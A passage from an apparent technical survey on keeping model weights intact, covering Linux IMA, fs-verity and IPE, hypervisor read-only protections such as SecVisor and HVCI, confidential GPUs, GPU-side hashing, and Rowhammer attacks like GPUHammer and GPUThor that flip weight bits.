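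The prototype also depended on the kernel it was meant to monitor. The kernel gave Xen the list of pages to watch and notified it when a program ended, and Xen then stopped watching that program's pages. An attacker with full control of the kernel could presumably send that notice while the program was still running. Bratus and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who could only manipulate page tables.

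### How IMA measures and appraises files

IMA has been part of Linux since 2009. It continues measured boot after the kernel has started, as the system opens files and runs programs. Bohling, Mueller and colleagues describe how it works in *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2020). Under a common built-in policy, IMA hashes kernel modules, programs before they run, libraries that programs load as code, and any file the administrator account (root) opens for reading.

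For each file, IMA adds an entry eᵢ to a log in the kernel. The entry contains the file's path and digest. IMA also extends one of the TPM's registers, normally number 10:

rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(eᵢ))

A remote verifier asks for the log and a signed copy of the register. It starts from the register's initial value, repeats the calculation for every entry, and compares the result with the signed value. If they match, nobody has removed or edited an entry. The verifier can then look up each digest in its list of approved files.

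This process, which IMA's developers call measurement, doesn't block anything. A separate IMA function, appraisal, checks a file against a digest or signature stored alongside it and denies access if they don't match. Measurement extends measured boot to files, and appraisal extends Secure Boot to them. Appraisal denies access only if an operator runs it in enforcing mode. In another mode, meant for setting up a system, IMA stores each file's current digest as the correct one.

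IMA's built-in policy would probably miss a model's weights, because inference servers often run under an ordinary user account and read weights as data. IMA would hash them only if the operator added a rule.

### Files changed between measuring and loading

IMA's designers knew that a file could change after IMA hashed it. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) explain in *Measurement Bypass-Protection* that Linux already prevented changes to programs mapped into memory, but not to scripts and configuration files that programs load through ordinary file reads.

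They therefore counted how many times each measured file was open. If any program requested write access to a file whose count was above zero, the kernel extended the TPM register with a random value and left that value out of the log. The write went ahead, but the log no longer matched the register, so the machine failed attestation until it rebooted. Bratus and colleagues later proposed the same method for memory.

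The kernel did the same if somebody opened the raw disk or the kernel's memory directly. When an administrator disconnected a disk, the kernel marked all measurements of the disk's files as out of date, because someone could edit them on another computer before reconnecting it. Sailer and colleagues report that normal use of their test system never invalidated the register.

All of these safeguards depend on the kernel detecting the change. If the disk itself starts returning different bytes, there is no write request or disconnection for the kernel to detect.

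### A disk that changes its answer

Bohling and colleagues built a disk that returns the approved file the first time the system reads it, so that IMA computes the expected digest, and an altered file on later reads. Their attacker controls a storage device or its firmware, but not the TPM or the boot settings. The attacker might have tampered with the device at the factory, in transit or during maintenance.

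The kernel rereads the file only if it has dropped some of the file's pages from the page cache to free memory. IMA doesn't rehash the file unless the kernel has recorded a change to it.

The experiment used a virtual machine with 512 MiB of memory, Linux 5.4, and IMA appraisal in enforcing mode. The test program contained a large array of zeros and reported any that had changed. IMA blocked an altered copy of the program on a normal disk, but allowed every test program to start from the malicious disk.

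A 1 MiB program that ran immediately was unaffected, because all of it was still in the cache. With a 768 MiB program, the disk replaced 201,202 of the array's 201,216 memory pages. In further tests, the program waited for two minutes while another program used up memory. The table gives the average share of the array that the disk replaced when the array was in the program's code section.

| Size of the test program | Other program uses 1 MiB | 128 MiB | 256 MiB | 384 MiB |
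|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| 64 MiB | 0% | 1% | 64% | 100% |
| 256 MiB | 12% | 48% | 84% | 100% |
| 384 MiB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Bohling and colleagues found that even a small program is vulnerable once memory is short enough. They give the number of runs behind each average as 20 in one place and 50 in another, but the pattern is clear either way.

They also ran a 1 MiB program twice and emptied the page cache between runs. The second run used the altered file, and IMA still didn't detect the change. This matters for servers that restart their software regularly, since the cache may have dropped a program's pages by the next start.

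In the experiment, the disk overwrote only an array that the test program read as data, so no malicious code ran. But the kernel fetches instructions from the same file in the same way, and Bohling and colleagues reasonably conclude that an attacker could replace those too.

They doubt that many victims would run a program larger than their computer's memory. This is more plausible for model weights. A server that keeps its weights on GPUs may have too little ordinary memory to hold the weight files, and would then have to read parts of them again after hashing. The host of a virtual machine can also do what the malicious disk does, without tampering with any hardware.

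### Checking files one page at a time

As a fix, Bohling and colleagues proposed that IMA hash files in blocks and check each block whenever the kernel reads it, as dm-verity does for whole disks. They worried about speed, because a TPM is slow and IMA would have to extend one of its registers for each block. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, a 140 GB model would need about 34 million log entries. They suggested larger blocks of perhaps 4 MiB, which would cut that to about 33,000.

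The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes a feature that protects an individual file with a hash tree like dm-verity's and makes the file's contents permanently read-only. One digest, computed from the root hash and a few details such as the file's size, identifies the whole file, so a single entry is enough to record it.

Zohar (2022) submitted a set of kernel patches, *ima*, to let IMA use the fs-verity digest. The change entered Linux 5.19 (Linux kernel, *Merge tag 'integrity-v5.19'*). IMA can now log the digest or verify a signature over it, and fs-verity checks later reads, which IMA does not do. With fs-verity, a read would fail if Bohling and colleagues' malicious disk returned an altered page.

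To get this protection, the operator has to enable fs-verity on each file and write an IMA rule that specifies the fs-verity digest. That digest differs from an ordinary hash of the same file, so it won't match the ordinary hashes a model's publisher lists.

A model loader can use fs-verity without IMA:

```
file = open(model_file)
if verity_digest(file) != approved_digest: refuse
model = load(file)       # the kernel checks each page it reads
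```

The kernel returns the digest immediately, whatever the file's size, because it built the hash tree when the operator enabled fs-verity. On its own, loading through one open file would only partly fix the path loader of Li and colleagues, but fs-verity also makes the kernel refuse writes to the file. Someone can still rename the file and put another in its place, so the loader has to load from the file it already opened instead of looking up the name again. As with dm-verity, the kernel doesn't check pages already in the page cache, so flaws that let an attacker change cached pages remain a risk.

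### Allowing only verified programs to run

fs-verity protects a file's contents but doesn't decide which files may run. Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a newer part of Linux, can make that decision. According to Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, an operator can block all programs except those from a dm-verity disk with an approved root hash, or those with an approved fs-verity digest. The kernel applies the rule when it starts a program, loads a library as code or loads a kernel module.

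IPE's developers chose dm-verity over IMA partly because, as their design notes explain, dm-verity also protects against a malicious disk like the one Bohling and colleagues built.

On a model server, IPE could stop an intruder from running a program they brought in. It wouldn't stop the approved inference server from opening the wrong weight file, because IPE has no rule for ordinary data reads. The operator would need another check for the weights, such as the loader above.

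IPE can't verify code that a program generates in memory while it runs, because there is no file to compare it with. A strict policy blocks such code, which could break some software, while a looser one lets it run unverified. IPE also can't verify scripts unless the interpreter has the kernel check them first.

An administrator can't install an unsigned policy that allows everything, because the kernel accepts only signed policies. However, the kernel documentation describes a setting that makes IPE log violations without blocking them, and a sufficiently privileged user can change it while the system is running. The operator would have to restrict that privilege as well.

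### Dependence on a correct kernel

IMA, fs-verity and IPE are part of the Linux kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can bypass them, just as they can bypass dm-verity. With IMA, the attacker can't erase earlier entries from the TPM, but can make the kernel stop adding new ones. The log and the register would still match, and the verifier would see a short list of approved files. IPE's documentation leaves attacks on the kernel to other defences.

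Mao and Chang (2025), in *PDRIMA*, make the same criticism of IMA and several of its later extensions, which "still depend on a correct REE kernel". ARM TrustZone divides a processor into a secure world and a normal world, known as the rich execution environment (REE). Other researchers have moved IMA's checks into the secure world so that an attacker who controls Linux can't disable them. Mao and Chang point out that software in the secure world also has flaws, and that those designs don't check it.

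The PDRIMA system hashes the secure world's own kernel and applications when they load, records the results in a log like IMA's, and hashes them again after a set interval. On a Raspberry Pi, it increased the secure world's start-up time from 285 to 376 milliseconds. Loading a small application took 88 milliseconds with appraisal, compared with 63 without PDRIMA.

PDRIMA still depends on a correct kernel, but it relies on the secure world's kernel instead of Linux's. The program that takes the measurements runs inside that kernel, which is one of the things it measures. An attacker who controlled the secure world's kernel could presumably disable the measurements, just as an attacker who controls Linux can disable IMA. Mao and Chang exclude TOCTOU attacks from their threat model, so they make no claim about malware that removes itself before the next check. Their experiments measure only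 speed and include no attacks.

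## Read-only code enforced by a hypervisor: SecVisor and its successors

IMA, fs-verity and IPE all depend on the Linux kernel, but a hypervisor runs below the kernel and can protect memory from it. Bratus and colleagues (2008) proposed using a hypervisor to detect writes to a program's code. A year earlier, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues (2007) had built *SecVisor*, a small hypervisor that blocks writes to the kernel's own code.

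### Two sets of page tables

The processor manages memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses. The kernel's page tables map each page to a physical address and set whether it can be read, written or executed.

Inside a virtual machine, this physical address isn't the real one. The hypervisor has its own tables, called second-level page tables, which translate it again:

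virtual address v → guest physical address G(v) → machine address N(G(v))

The kernel controls the guest page tables, and the hypervisor controls the nested page tables. The processor allows a write only if the permissions in both sets of tables allow it.

An attacker who takes over the kernel can take a page that the hypervisor has made read-only and mark it as writable in the kernel's tables. The hypervisor's tables still forbid the write, so the processor stops it and hands control to the hypervisor. The attacker can't edit the hypervisor's tables because they are in memory that the virtual machine has no address for. *A virtual journey*, by the security company Quarkslab, likewise explains that malware in the Windows kernel could once give itself access to any physical page by editing the page tables, but can't reach the tables that virtualisation adds.

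SecVisor uses these permissions to enforce a rule called W⊕X, under which a page of kernel memory can be writable or executable but not both while the kernel is running. An attacker can write new instructions into a data page, but the processor won't run them, and the attacker can't write to the pages that the processor will run.

### How SecVisor protects the kernel

SecVisor runs a single Linux system and protects its kernel in four ways:

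1. It hashes the kernel's code at start-up, and the code of every module (an add-on to the kernel) that Linux loads later. It approves the code only if the digest is on the user's list.
2. It makes the approved pages read-only and executable. If the processor tries to run any other page with kernel privileges, SecVisor stops the kernel.
3. It controls how the processor enters kernel mode, the privileged state in which the kernel runs. The processor can enter only at addresses that the kernel has registered, and SecVisor checks that all of them lead to approved code. When the kernel hands control back to an ordinary program, SecVisor makes sure that the processor leaves kernel mode.
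4. It blocks direct memory access by devices such as network cards, by marking the approved pages as off limits in the memory controller.

The prototype's list contains SHA-1 digests. Researchers have since produced different files with the same SHA-1 digest, so a new version would need a stronger hash function.

When Linux loads a module, it adjusts the code to the load address, so the bytes that run differ from the bytes on the list. SecVisor checks the original bytes and then makes the adjustment itself. The user has to trust SecVisor to do this correctly, just as a client has to trust a loader that converts weights to another format.

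Seshadri and colleagues note that SecVisor could also record the digests for remote attestation. They argue that the attestation report would have no check-to-use gap, because nobody could change kernel code without SecVisor hashing it again. A digest taken at load time would therefore still match the kernel code weeks later.

When loading a module, SecVisor hashes it before blocking writes to its pages, according to the SecVisor paper. This may leave a short gap in which the pages could change after the check. The kernel can't run during that gap because the design assumes a single processor, but it appears that a device could still write to the pages. Blocking writes before hashing would avoid this.

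### Size and speed

Seshadri and colleagues kept SecVisor small so that people could check all of it. The part that stays active after start-up has 1,112 lines of code in the version for second-level page tables. The kernel can make only two kinds of request to SecVisor. To adapt the Linux kernel, which has about 4.3 million lines, they added 12 lines and deleted 81.

AMD processors with second-level page tables were not yet on sale, so the researchers could run that version only in a simulator and did not measure its speed. They instead measured a 1,739-line version that uses shadow page tables, where the hypervisor keeps one combined page table for the processor and updates it whenever the kernel changes its own. The table below gives running times as multiples of those on ordinary Linux.

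| Task | SecVisor | Xen |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of the 12 programs in a processor benchmark | 1.06 to 1.10 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| The remaining program, a compiler | 1.93 | 1.16 |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 2.19 | 1.11 |
| Unpacking the Linux source code | 1.40 | 1.14 |
| Creating and changing many small files | 1.86 | 1.00 |

Programs that mostly compute slowed only slightly, while programs that often call the kernel or keep changing the memory they use took up to 2.19 times as long. A call to the kernel and back took 0.10 microseconds on ordinary Linux and 25.6 with SecVisor. When Seshadri and colleagues tested a version that had the shadow tables but did not switch execute permissions each time the processor entered or left the kernel, the call again took 0.10 microseconds. The delay therefore came mainly from switching permissions, which keeping a page read-only does not require.

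### Two flaws in the memory mappings

The SecVisor paper assumes that SecVisor has no vulnerabilities and suggests that its small size would make this possible to prove. A year later, some of the same researchers tried to prove it. In *Attacking, repairing, and verifying SecVisor*, Franklin, Seshadri and colleagues describe two flaws they found in the design. They exploited both to run their own code inside a Linux kernel that SecVisor was protecting.

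Both flaws were in the way SecVisor copied entries from the kernel's page tables into its shadow tables. Let T(v) be the physical page that the virtual address v leads to. To protect an approved page p, a hypervisor has to enforce two conditions:

- No address v with T(v) = p is writable.
- Every address v that should contain approved code has an approved page as T(v).

If the hypervisor doesn't enforce the first condition, an attacker can create an alias, a second address for the same page, and change the page through it while the usual address stays read-only. If the hypervisor doesn't enforce the second, the attacker can leave the approved page unchanged and redirect its address to a page of unapproved code.

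The 2007 paper describes both dangers and lists a check against each, yet the flaws remained in a program of fewer than 2,000 lines. Second-level page tables make aliases easier to handle because every virtual address the kernel creates for a page goes through the hypervisor's tables, which can forbid writes to that page. The hypervisor must still ensure that its own tables don't give the same memory two different permissions, and it must separately block writes from devices.

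Franklin and colleagues used Murphi to find the flaws. Murphi is a model checker, a program that tries every sequence of steps a system's model allows. They modelled the attacker as code that tries to write everywhere it shouldn't. They then redesigned the memory protection, verified the new design with Murphi, and found that their attacks no longer worked on the repaired program.

The number of possible states grows very quickly with the amount of memory, so the researchers could check only models with three or four pages. Checking four pages took over 100 times as long as checking three, and checking five exceeded the available computing resources. A real machine has millions of pages, and an attack could conceivably need more than four.

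Later work ruled this out for systems like SecVisor. Jia's *Software Model Checking Secure Systems* describes theorems showing that if an attack exists with page tables of any size, one also exists with small page tables. So if the model checker finds no attack on the small model, there is none on a larger one. But these results apply to a model, which Franklin and colleagues wrote by hand, so the real program could still contain a mistake that the model leaves out.

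### Windows and Linux

Windows now uses the same rule on ordinary computers. Its hypervisor divides the system into virtual trust levels. According to Microsoft, the hypervisor manages each level's memory permissions, and the design allows up to 16 levels, though Windows currently uses two. The normal kernel runs at level 0 and a smaller "secure kernel" runs at level 1.

The memory integrity feature, also called hypervisor-protected code integrity (HVCI), checks kernel code at the more privileged level. Microsoft states that a page of kernel memory becomes executable only after passing this check, and that executable pages are never writable. Microsoft's *Enable virtualization-based protection of code integrity* explains that the design assumes an attacker can compromise the normal kernel. The feature is on by default in new installations of Windows 11 on computers that meet Microsoft's requirements.

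HVCI has had flaws too. In March 2024, Microsoft published *Hypervisor-Protected Code Integrity (HVCI) Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, a notice about a way around the protection. A verifier who relies on such a layer therefore needs to know whether it is on and which version is running.

A newer feature, Hypervisor-enforced Paging Translation (HVPT), guards against redirected addresses. Normally the processor finds a page through tables that the kernel can edit. For addresses under HVPT, it uses separate tables that the hypervisor protects. Microsoft says that changing the kernel's tables has no effect on these addresses. HVPT is on by default on Windows 11 24H2 and Windows Server 2025 hosts, but it requires HVCI and a recent Intel vPro processor.

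Linux developers have proposed a similar protection called Heki (hypervisor-enforced kernel integrity), and Microsoft engineers published experimental patches for it in 2023. The kernel in a virtual machine sends KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, a list of pages to keep unchanged, and KVM enforces this in the second-level page tables. The kernel has to send the list before an attacker takes control, because a compromised kernel could leave pages off it.

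KVM is far larger than SecVisor, so it is harder to check for flaws. In *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues at Columbia University moved the parts of KVM that security depends on into a small core and verified that core. Their proof applies to machines with several processors, whereas SecVisor supported only one.

### What a rule for code leaves out

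SecVisor and HVCI protect code that runs in kernel mode. Inference servers and agent programs normally run in user mode, with fewer privileges, and data determines most of their behaviour.

| What an intruder changes | Does SecVisor prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Code in the kernel | Yes |
| Code of the inference server or agent program | No, because it runs in user mode |
| A Python script | No, because the interpreter reads it as data |
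| A function pointer (a stored address that determines which code runs next) | No, unless it is one of the registered entry points to the kernel |
| Settings, system prompts and tool definitions | No |
| Model weights | No |

SecVisor would not have stopped the attack in which Bratus and colleagues changed one byte of a login program, because the login program runs in user mode and the page tables they edited to reach it are kernel data. Seshadri and colleagues think SecVisor could protect user programs too, but they expect this to be slower because those programs' pages switch between code and data more often.

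Even inside the kernel, an attacker can do harm without adding code. The SecVisor paper acknowledges that an attacker could overwrite a stored address so that approved functions run in an unintended order, or change a value the kernel uses to make a decision. *Myth and Truth about Hypervisor-Based Kernel Protector* (Han, 2017) describes SecVisor as protecting only static parts of the kernel, such as code and read-only data. Han's survey of malicious kernel software includes programs that change only dynamic data, such as the kernel's list of loaded modules.

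The page-cache flaws of 2026 are another example. One of them, Copy Fail, changed cached files through the kernel's own approved code. The rule would have allowed such a change to a cached weight file, because the file is data.

### Read-only pages for weights

A hypervisor can also make data read-only. Microsoft's *Introducing Kernel Data Protection* (2020) describes how Windows does this for kernel-mode software. A driver can make part of its own program file read-only in memory, or request memory that it can fill only once. After that, the hypervisor blocks all writes from the normal kernel and the software running on it. The feature works with any memory except executable pages, which HVCI already covers.

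Microsoft designed this for kernel data, but a model server could use the same method:

```
region = allocate(size)
copy(weights, region)
make_read_only(region)       # the hypervisor refuses later writes
if H(region) != approved_digest: stop
model = build_from_memory(region)
```

The region has to become read-only before the server hashes it. Otherwise, someone could change the weights after the check but before the protection begins. A trusted layer below the kernel should compute the hash, because a compromised kernel could make an ordinary program report success.

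If the hypervisor protected the cached pages of a weight file in this way, it would block Copy Fail's four-byte write, as well as writes by an administrator or by an intruder with full control of the kernel.

Redirected addresses are a greater danger for weights than for code. When the server reads a weight at address v, it receives

b(t) = M_t(N_t(G_t(v)))

where M_t(p) is the content of memory at machine address p at time t. Read-only permission keeps M constant for the approved pages, and the hypervisor can keep N constant as well. But the kernel controls G and can make v lead to a different page. If that page is supposed to contain kernel code, the processor refuses to run it unless SecVisor has approved it. Altered weights only have to be readable, which ordinary memory is. The hypervisor would therefore have to fix the translation too, as HVPT does for the addresses it protects.

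Making the weights read-only should not slow the server much while it answers requests. The processor already checks permissions on every memory access in a virtual machine, and the permissions on the weights would not change. Processors also support 2 MiB pages, so the hypervisor would need only about 67,000 table entries for a 140 GB model. Seshadri and colleagues did not test large read-only data regions, so this is an estimate based on how the mechanism works.

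Updating the weights is harder. To switch models without interruption, an operator has to load and check the new version while the old one is still in memory, which takes 280 GB for two 140 GB models. Otherwise, the operator has to stop the server during the switch. Reinforcement learning that keeps adjusting the weights would need a newly protected copy after every update.

Adapters fit read-only memory better if the server doesn't merge them into the base weights. In the calculation W + s·BA, the base weights W can stay read-only while the server loads new matrices B and A into a small separate region. A server that adds the adapter into W to save time would have to write a new copy of the affected weights. In either case, the scaling factor s and the record of which adapter to use need the same protection.

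The hypervisor also needs a rule for releasing protected pages. When Linux unloads a module, SecVisor makes its pages writable again but also removes permission to execute them, so nobody can change the old code and then run it. That doesn't protect weights, because the server could go on reading their pages after release. The simplest safe rule for weights is to keep their pages read-only until the virtual machine shuts down.

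On a server with a GPU, these protections would cover only the copy of the weights in ordinary memory. The GPU has its own memory and page tables, which the driver inside the virtual machine normally manages. A hypervisor that controls only the CPU's page tables can't stop the driver from overwriting weights on the GPU. A ban on writes also doesn't stop faults or physical attacks that change the stored bits directly.

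### Who controls the hypervisor

A company that runs its own servers can use a hypervisor to protect its models from an intruder in one of its virtual machines. This doesn't help a tenant who rents a virtual machine and distrusts the cloud operator, because the operator controls the hypervisor. Seshadri and colleagues put SecVisor below the kernel because more privileged software can change the protections of less privileged software. For the same reason, the operator can temporarily allow writes to the tenant's read-only weights and restore the ban before anyone looks.

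This matters even if the operator is honest, because an attacker who takes over the hypervisor gains the operator's control of the page tables. The Columbia researchers note that cloud hypervisors have become large and complex, and that large programs contain many vulnerabilities.

A confidential virtual machine keeps the host out of its memory, but it then needs another component to protect its weights from its own kernel. AMD's SEV-SNP has privilege levels for this purpose. Omega's design relies on them, but its prototype left them out. Software at the highest level can limit what the levels below it may do with each page. The US patent *Controlling access to pages in a memory in a computing device* (Kaplan, 2020) describes such a mechanism. The processor looks up a memory page in a "reverse map table" and checks whether the current privilege level may perform the requested type of access.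 Since the table is organised by physical page, the same restrictions apply when software reaches the page through another address mapped to it.

A small monitor at the highest level could copy the weights into memory, remove write permission for the levels below, and then check the digest. Neither the host nor the machine's own kernel could overwrite the weights afterwards. The processor measures the monitor at launch, so a remote client can verify that it is the expected program. The client must still trust the monitor's code and AMD's hardware and firmware. The kernel could still redirect the server's addresses to other pages, unless the monitor controlled how those addresses are translated.

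Apple designs the processors, writes the operating system and operates the servers for Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs larger AI models for its phones and computers. Each server runs only code on a signed list. A separate security processor loads the list, and software can't add to it while the server is running. The servers also can't compile new code as they run. As with a Mac's system disk, the operating system checks data from the model files against a tree of hashes when reading it. Apple publishes the server software for outside inspection, and a user's device sends requests only to servers whose software is in a public log. Users can therefore find out which software Apple has approved, but they depend on Apple's hardware and operating system to keep the weights unchanged after the server has read them.

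## Weights altered in memory: GPU faults and physical attacks

Most large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory. Once the server has copied the weights there, it stops reading them from disk, so dm-verity, which checks data as it is read from disk, no longer protects them. A hypervisor that controls only the CPU's page tables can't make the GPU's copy read-only either. Keeping that copy unchanged depends on the GPU's own isolation and on memory chips that store data without errors.

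### What a confidential GPU isolates and reports

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends a confidential virtual machine to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on servers with Intel TDX. The GPU starts in a confidential state and encrypts the data it exchanges with the CPU and with any other GPUs in the server. The host carries the data between CPU and GPU but can't read the weights in it.

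The H100 stores the weights unencrypted once they arrive. Its memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, and the GPU blocks the host from accessing them.

The client receives a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a separate report from the GPU. As the list by Spina and colleagues showed, the GPU's report contains no digest of the weights, so it would be the same whichever model the GPU held. The client has to reach the weights through a longer chain:

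TDX quote → approved loading program → digest of the weights → copy on the GPU

The last step holds if the program sends the GPU the same bytes that it hashed. But the driver inside the virtual machine can write to GPU memory at any time afterward, and a new GPU report would not show the change.

### Hashing the weights on the GPU

A program can also hash the copy of the weights in GPU memory. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents software that does this and compares the result with a digest signed by the model's publisher. The software is meant to be faster than hashing on a CPU, which took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. It is also meant to support servers that load weights from storage straight into GPU memory, so that no program on the CPU handles them.

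PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, keeps each layer's weights together but scatters the layers around GPU memory. The fastest of Gan and Ghodsi's methods hashes the layers in place. A lookup table gives each GPU thread the address of its own block, normally 8,192 bytes, and thousands of threads hash their blocks at once. The GPU then combines the digests in pairs until one is left, forming a Merkle tree with two branches per node, compared with dm-verity's 128. This took 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, which occupied 8.6 GB. Another method first copied all the layers into one continuous region of memory, which took an extra 8.6 GB.

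On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, the fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The highest figure is for SHA-3. With SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions for, the best result was about 30 times as fast. The CPU baseline also appears to have hashed the weights as one long sequence. The test machine's 64-core processor could have hashed a tree in parallel too, so some of the gain probably comes from the tree rather than the GPU.

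Even so, the GPU is fast enough to make hashing large models practical. If the 26 seconds were for SHA-3, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds, and at that rate it would hash 140 GB in under two seconds.

Hashing the weights on the GPU removes one part of the check-to-use gap because the hash covers the copy that the model will use. If someone replaces the model file after a CPU program has hashed it, or alters the weights in a buffer on their way to the GPU, the GPU hash detects the change that the earlier hash missed. The path loader that Li and colleagues tested would have failed this check.

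The GPU hashes its memory once and then reads the weights for as long as the server runs, so b(t_use) can still differ from b(t_check). Gan and Ghodsi's threat model therefore covers only tampering before the weights reach GPU memory. They also assume that the user's machine is secure. The CPU starts the hashing program and acts on the result, so an attacker who controlled the driver could make the program hash an untouched copy of the weights while the model used a different copy.

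The signed digest also has to match the weights in the form the GPU holds. A server that converts them to lower precision or splits them across several GPUs would need a digest for each resulting part.

Gan and Ghodsi ran the software on commercially available GPUs. An A100, an A30 and a V100 produced the same digests as an A6000. All four cards are older than Hopper, the first NVIDIA generation to support confidential computing. It seems possible to run the software in confidential mode on existing hardware, but they only suggest doing so. They also didn't fully test direct loading, because they used a compatibility mode in which the data still passes through CPU memory.

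The manufacturer would need to provide new firmware or hardware to include the weights in the GPU's own signed report, or to add write protection that the driver couldn't remove. Intel's TDX Connect, which needs support in both the CPU and the device, lets a trust domain and a device exchange data without an intermediate copy. That would remove one place where weights could change, but TDX Connect doesn't measure the weights.

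### Bit flips in GPU memory

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, it can disturb the cells in nearby rows and change the bits they store. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. They had studied it on CPUs for years before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that it also works on a separate graphics card.

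The attacker is another customer who runs ordinary programs on the same GPU, without administrator rights. Some clouds let customers take turns on one GPU, and each customer's data can stay in its memory between turns. The attacker's program accesses only its own memory, but the neighbouring rows may hold another customer's model.

Lin and colleagues tested four banks (sections of memory) on each of three GPUs, with error correction switched off. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, the same type of card that Gan and Ghodsi used for most of their tests. An A100 and a laptop RTX 3080 had none. The A6000 and the RTX 3080 both use GDDR6 memory, so memory type alone doesn't determine whether a card is vulnerable.

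The damage depends on which bit of a weight changes. In the 16-bit format that Lin and colleagues attacked, most numbers have the value

±2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

where E is a five-bit exponent and M is a ten-bit fraction. A weight of 0.02 has E = 9. If its highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, E becomes 25 and the weight becomes about 1,311, which is 2¹⁶ times as large. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position. A flip in the fraction changes the weight by 50% at most.

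They tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models, with 50 attempts for each model and flip. The table gives the average accuracy across the five models after the most damaging attempt on each.

| Bit that flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit, first location | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| Highest exponent bit, second location | 71.26% | 0.09% |
| Lowest fraction bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |
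| Seventh fraction bit from the lowest | 71.26% | 71.24% |

One changed bit was therefore enough to make a model useless. With the first exponent flip, the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy, on average, after eight of the 50 attempts. The same attack on 32-bit weights did little damage because none of the flips fell on the highest exponent bit.

Lin and colleagues did not test language models, many of which use another 16-bit format, bfloat16. Its highest exponent bit is in the same position, and flipping that bit would multiply a typical weight by 2¹²⁸.

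An operator would soon notice a model that gets almost every answer wrong. To change a model's behaviour only on chosen inputs, an attacker would need control over which weights change, and eight fixed locations give little control. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research on using bit flips to insert such backdoors, but they didn't try to insert one themselves.

### Why read-only memory can still change

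The processor checks write permission when a program tries to write to an address, but during a Rowhammer attack no program writes to the weights. The attacker accesses memory it is allowed to use, and this changes the weights inside the memory chip. The weights can therefore change even if a hypervisor keeps every address translation fixed and refuses every write to them.

The page tables are in memory too, so a bit flip can change where an address leads or whether a program may write to it. *GPUBreach* (2026) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables to give an unprivileged program access to other programs' GPU memory. An attacker with that access can overwrite a model's weights with any values. *GPUBreach* also changed a model's compiled GPU code, which degraded the model less conspicuously than earlier attacks had. Rehashing the weights would not have revealed this, because only the code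 had changed.

They then took over the whole computer from the GPU, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of CPU memory a device can reach. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reach CPU memory, but Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that they need the IOMMU off, which is the default in BIOS settings.

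### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with each group of data bits, called a word. The usual kind can correct one wrong bit in a word and detect two. ECC is optional on the A6000 and off by default. Lin and colleagues reported that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used 6.5% of memory.

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by recommending that users switch ECC on, according to Tom's Hardware. In a customer notice titled *GPUHammer*, AMD recommends the same defence for its GDDR6 cards. The advice was sound at the time, because GPUHammer and the three attacks that followed it caused only tens of flips per bank, and ECC was enough to stop them.

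In September 2026, *GPUThor* described an attack on cards with ECC switched on. GPUThor varies the rates at which it accesses its chosen rows, which earlier attacks had kept largely uniform. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off. At that density, several flips can fall in the same word.

Three bit flips in one word can defeat the error correction. In a code that corrects one error and detects two, any two valid words differ in at least four bits, so three flips can leave a word one bit away from a different valid word. The memory controller then changes that bit, "corrects" the data to the wrong value and reports no uncorrectable error. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, nobody will find the error if the data is a weight. The attack can also take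 over the host computer, or cause so many errors that the GPU reports itself as defective within a day.

The researchers confirmed the attack on four workstation cards. They found no flips in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the A100 and H100 use, or in the newer GDDR7. The Next Web also relays a report that the takeover method could work on the A100 because its error correction is of the same class, but an attacker would first need bit flips, which neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor produced on HBM. These results don't rule out flips on the A100. Lin and colleagues note that its memory corrects single errors inside the chip, so a test can miss flips that do occur.

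Confidential mode also helps because it assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine, so another customer's data can't be in the same memory bank. Lin and colleagues conclude that this blocks their attack. But confidential mode wouldn't separate the model from a hostile program in the same virtual machine, such as code that an agent runs on the GPU. The researchers left attacks inside such virtual machines to future work.

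### Encryption, integrity and freshness

A person with physical access to a server can attack the CPU's memory too. TEEs encrypt it, so someone who reads the chips or the wires can't directly read the data. In simplified form, the processor stores

C = E_K(a, P)

where P is the data, a is its address and K is a key that stays inside the processor.

Encrypting memory doesn't by itself prevent changes to it. In *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016), researchers imitated AMD's memory encryption in software, altered a running program's encrypted memory, and used the resulting errors to recover a user's private key. With AES-XTS, changing one encrypted bit scrambles the whole 16-byte block when the processor decrypts it. An attacker can therefore damage the eight 16-bit model weights in a block but can't choose their new values.

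An integrity tag would let the processor detect the damage, but not a replay, in which someone restores old encrypted data together with its old tag. For example, if an administrator withdraws an agent's permission to make payments, someone could reinstate it by restoring the encrypted memory and tag from before the change. Weights that never change are less exposed, because a replay could only bring back whatever the same memory held before the weights were loaded.

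To prevent replay, the tag has to include a number n that increases with every write:

T = MAC_K(a, n, C)

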